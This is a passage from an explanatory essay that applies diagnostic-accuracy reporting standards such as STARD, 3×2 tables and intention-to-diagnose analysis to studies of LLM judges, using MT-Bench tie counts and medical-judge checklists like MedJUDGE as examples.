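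For valid results, Shinkins and colleagues recommend a 3×2 table, which adds a row for inconclusive results to the usual rows for positive and negative ones. They illustrate the problem with a study of CT urography, a scan of the urinary tract, in 747 patients who might have had bladder cancer. Five scans failed for technical reasons that had nothing to do with the disease, and another 111 were inconclusive. The counts below fit all the percentages that Shinkins and colleagues give, although the true counts may differ by a few patients:

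| Scan result | Bladder cancer | No bladder cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 127 | 1 |
| Inconclusive | 12 | 99 |
| Negative | 8 | 495 |

Without the inconclusive scans in the middle row, sensitivity is 94% and specificity is 100%, so the scan looks almost perfect. Coverage, which medical researchers call the test yield, is 85%. Correct results make up 99% of the conclusive scans but 84% of all valid scans.

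The researchers were considering the scan as a replacement for examining the bladder with a flexible camera. Patients with an inconclusive scan would still need a camera examination, as they would after a positive scan. If inconclusive scans are therefore counted as positive, sensitivity is 95% and specificity is 83%, and only 58% of patients with a "positive" result have cancer, compared with 99% when inconclusive scans are left out.

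The same reasoning applies to a safety judge that sends undecided transcripts to a person. An evaluator should count the real failures among those transcripts as caught and the harmless ones as false alarms. If the system instead releases undecided outputs, the failures among them count as misses.

### The intention-to-diagnose analysis

A stricter method counts every unreadable result as an error, either a false negative if the patient has the disease or a false positive if not. Researchers call this an intention-to-diagnose analysis because it includes everyone the doctors meant to diagnose with the test.

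Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey used it in 2012 to reassess coronary CT angiography, a scan that looks for narrowed heart arteries. They found 26 studies, with 2,298 patients, that reported enough detail to calculate accuracy both with and without the unreadable scans. Schütz (2013), in *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise*, a doctoral thesis built on that work, reports that counting the unreadable scans lowered sensitivity from 98.2% to 92.7%. With those scans excluded, a positive result was 9.1 times as likely in patients with narrowed arteries as in other patients, but counting the scans reduced this ratio to 4.4.

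Ma, Suri and Chu (2014), in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, reanalysed the same 26 studies with a slightly different model and also give specificity:

| Treatment of unreadable scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | 98.0% | 87.4% |
| Count them all as positive | 98.1% | 75.9% |
| Count them all as negative | 91.7% | 89.0% |
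| Count them all as errors | 91.7% | 76.2% |

Ma and colleagues, who treat unreadable scans as missing data, argue that the last row is too pessimistic. If, among patients with the disease and separately among those without it, a scan is equally likely to be unreadable whether it would have been right or wrong, the readable scans are a fair sample of each group. Excluding the unreadable ones then doesn't bias sensitivity or specificity. In one of their simulations, the test had a true sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, and 10% of results were missing at random. Excluding the missing results gave nearly correct estimates, while the intention-to-diagnose analysis gave about 61% and 79%.

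Both analyses can be right because they answer different questions. Ma and colleagues estimate how accurate the scan is when it can be read. Schuetz and colleagues estimate how often a patient who has the scan receives a correct result, which matters more to a hospital deciding whether to buy the scanner.

Excluding cases assumes that they don't differ systematically from the cases kept, and this also needs checking each time. Shinkins and colleagues cite a study of heart ultrasound in which the amount of calcium in a valve was related to whether doctors could interpret the image. For an AI judge, the assumption is reasonable when some replies are missing because of a server fault. It is much less reasonable when cases are excluded because the judge reversed its verdict after the answers swapped places, since reversals are more common when the compared chatbots are close in ability.

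### Ties are only partly like inconclusive results

A tie can be the correct verdict when two answers are equally good, whereas an inconclusive scan is never a correct diagnosis. An evaluator therefore shouldn't count every tie as an error.

A verdict that changes with the order of the answers is closer to an inconclusive scan. The judge has given two valid replies that conflict about which answer is better, and running the same pair again would probably not help. Studies should therefore count reversed verdicts separately from declared ties. Zheng and colleagues combined the two in their main agreement figures, which is reasonable for scoring but hides how often the judge was inconsistent.

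The human reference can also be inconclusive. In the heart-scan studies, the reference examination was unreadable in only about 0.1% of cases, so a table with two columns was enough. Ties are far more common when people compare chatbots, so a study of pairwise judging needs three columns for people's votes (first answer, second answer, tie). It also needs four rows for the judge's verdicts (the same three plus "reversed"). A study of a pass/fail judge usually needs only the 3×2 table, with a middle row for undecided outputs, unless the human raters can also answer "unsure".

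### A flow account of the MT-Bench votes

The 2023 MT-Bench study shows what a STARD flow diagram could add. The table covers GPT-4 and the first turn only, and the counts marked "about" are estimates from rounded percentages:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible comparisons (80 questions, 15 pairs of models) | 1,200 |
| Comparisons lost because participants skipped the question | Needed for a full account |
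| Human votes compared with GPT-4's verdict, some on the same comparison | 1,343 |
| Dropped because both called a tie | About 156 |
| Dropped because only one named a winner | About 328 |
| Votes left for the agreement rate without ties | 859 |
| Same winner | About 730 |
| Opposite winners | About 129 |

Placing this table beside the 85% agreement rate would show readers that the rate covers 64% of the votes and that about two-thirds of the dropped votes were disagreements.

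Readers could also work out how much the treatment of ties matters. The EQUATOR Network describes a worst-case analysis, which counts all indeterminate results as wrong, and a best-case analysis, which counts them all as right. For GPT-4, these give 54% (730 of 1,343) and 90% (1,214 of 1,343). For two people judging the same answers, the limits are 54% and 87%. The worst case is too strict here because it counts a tie as wrong even when both judges agree on it. The 66% agreement that Zheng and colleagues report with ties included lies between the limits.

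The table still lacks a count of the comparisons that participants skipped, and the 328 mixed votes combine two problems. When only the person called a tie, GPT-4 may have exaggerated a small difference. When only GPT-4 failed to name a winner, it may have been inconsistent or missed a real difference. A full cross-tabulation would separate these two cases.

The item on severity would require the researchers to report the same counts for each pair of models, since GPT-4 reversed its verdicts much more often when the models were close in ability. The item on intended use would require them to state whether they meant the 85% to support ranking six chatbots, for which the evidence is much better, or trusting a verdict on one pair of answers.

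### How studies of medical AI judges report now

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies, found by searching six databases for work published up to January 2026. Of these, 36 (73.5%) reported no test for bias in the judge. Only three studies tested whether the order of the answers changed the judge's verdict, and none tested whether the judge could tell minor errors from life-threatening ones. About 40% did not report the judge's instructions, which are needed to repeat the evaluation.

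Agreement was between 0.82 and 0.93 for structured documentation, such as checking whether a note was complete, and between 0.47 and 0.71 for complex reasoning. On complex reasoning, doctors often agreed with one another no more than they agreed with the judge. These ranges are hard to interpret without knowing which cases each study left out. The review assessed how rigorous validation was by looking at bias testing and the involvement of human experts, so it doesn't show how many studies reported their exclusions.

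The other review, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, covers 134 studies and found that judges often agreed moderately to strongly with experts. For each study, the reviewers recorded the agreement measures, the results, the size of the validation sample and whether anyone had compared the judge with human experts. They don't mention recording how many cases were excluded. Without that number, a review can list an agreement rate from all cases beside one from easy cases, and readers can't tell which is which. Adding fields for the numbers of eligible and analysed cases would be a small change, though the reviewers would probably have to leave many of them empty.

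### Reporting lists written for AI judges

Researchers have begun to write lists for AI judges, but most of these lists concentrate on bias and consistency. Norman and colleagues propose a Minimum Viable Validation Protocol with five steps:

- Report a chance-corrected measure, such as kappa, as the main result.
- Show the judge each pair in both orders and measure its preference for one position.
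- Repeat the test at least three times.
- Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.
- If the judge is highly consistent, check that it isn't consistently favouring one position.

A developer could follow all five steps on a set with no close comparisons. None of the steps requires developers to report the number of excluded items, the coverage, or separate results for hard items. Even two benchmarks of different kinds could both omit the developer's borderline cases. However, Norman and colleagues plan to release every verdict from their tests, which would let readers apply their own rules and make up for many gaps in a written report.

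The list by Abou Mrad and colleagues is closer to STARD. For each criterion, researchers would report results separately for cases on which clinicians agreed and cases on which they disagreed, and say whether a different defensible label would have changed the conclusion. For yes-or-no criteria, they would publish the full two-by-two table and the number of indeterminate labels. They would also state their rules for excluded cases and invalid outputs, and report results from random samples separately from results from samples with extra high-risk cases.

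Abou Mrad and colleagues also want researchers to list the criteria they considered but dropped while writing the judge's instructions. This would reveal filtering that happens earlier, when researchers choose the criteria. If a team drops "Is the note complete enough?" because clinicians can't agree on it, reported agreement will probably rise even though the judge hasn't improved.

The list requires studies to state their exclusion rules, but it doesn't mention coverage by name or explicitly require the number of cases each rule removed. A study could therefore satisfy the list and still leave readers unable to calculate what share of cases the final figure includes. Separating agreed cases from split ones also doesn't fully show which cases are difficult, because AI judges can fail on omissions that clinicians would all recognise once someone pointed them out.

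MedJUDGE, a framework proposed by Li, Akhtar and colleagues, sets stricter requirements as the risk to patients rises. At every risk level, developers must check whether a judge's scores change with the order of the answers, the scoring scale or the length of the text. The order and the scale must each account for less than 5% variation in scores, a limit the researchers describe as a starting point that still needs testing. For moderate- and high-risk uses, a single missing critical safety test blocks deployment. One of these tests gives the judge known errors of varying severity.

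That test addresses how serious an error is, not how hard it is to detect, since a tenfold overdose may be as easy to find as a misspelled drug name. MedJUDGE's table of requirements includes neither exclusion counts nor coverage.

| List | Results by difficulty | Number of exclusions | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum Viable Validation Protocol | No, but requires two kinds of benchmark | No | No |
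| List for clinical AI judges | By whether clinicians agreed or split | Indeterminate labels only; rules for the rest | Not required by name |
| MedJUDGE | By severity of the error | Not in its table of requirements | Not in its table of requirements |
| STARD-AI (for diagnostic AI) | By severity of disease | Yes, in the flow diagram | Readers can calculate it from the diagram |

A developer could combine the lists, because the bias checks from the first three reveal little about how cases were selected, and a flow diagram can't reveal position bias.

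### Whether STARD improved reporting

Reporting has improved only slowly since 2003. Bossuyt and colleagues cite evaluations in which studies published after STARD reported an average of 1.4 more items than earlier ones (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.2).

*Quality of reporting in cardiac MRI, CT and SPECT diagnostic accuracy studies* compared heart-imaging studies from before and after the STARD checklist appeared. Adherence to the checklist rose from 65.3% to 74.1% for MRI and from 61.6% to 79.0% for CT, but stayed at about 72% for SPECT, which uses a radioactive tracer. Adjusted for the journals' impact factors, adherence was flat before 2003 and then rose by about 1.5 percentage points a year. That timing suggests STARD helped, though other campaigns for better reporting began in the same period. A journal's impact factor predicted reporting quality better than whether its instructions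 to authors mentioned STARD.

Making the list compulsory may help more. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory to use the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy?* scored 66 studies, each out of 29 points. Studies from 2019 scored 2.2 points higher than those from 2015 (interval 1.2 to 3.3), but the median across all 66 was only 18.5. Few authors seem to use the list when it is optional. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* examined 74 studies of bedside ultrasound, and only five mentioned following the list.

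These totals give every item equal weight, and some items are easy to report. All 74 ultrasound studies stated their objectives, yet they reported an average of only 19.7 of the 30 items. Studies tend to report the items that expose selection less often. *The quality of reporting of primary test accuracy studies* covered 300 studies in obstetrics and gynaecology, most of which predate STARD, and found that fewer than half adequately described how they had sampled patients or gave a table of results. Shinkins and colleagues combined 22 reviews covering 1,156 studies and found that only 35% adequately reported whether there had been inconclusive results.

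Complete reporting doesn't improve a study's sample. A study that compared gravely ill patients with healthy volunteers could report all 30 STARD items and still give a misleading accuracy figure. For this reason, the EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* warns against using STARD to assess how well researchers designed a study, and recommends separate tools for that, such as QUADAS-2. If a study of an AI judge never collected labels for close comparisons, a flow diagram will show that they are missing, but reweighting the other comparisons can't make up for them.

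Readers may also overlook what a study reports, as the often-repeated "over 80%" from MT-Bench shows. An abstract would be harder to quote misleadingly if it gave the coverage in the same sentence, such as "85% agreement on the 64% of votes where both judges picked a clear winner."

The objection is weaker when researchers use the checklist before they collect data. The EQUATOR Network suggests using STARD's introduction and methods items to write study protocols, and McKinney and colleagues also recommend using reporting checklists at the design stage. Developers who have to state in advance how they will sample outputs and handle ties and disputed items can still choose a random sample and pay for extra labels on the hard cases, whereas once the labelling budget is spent they can only report what is missing.
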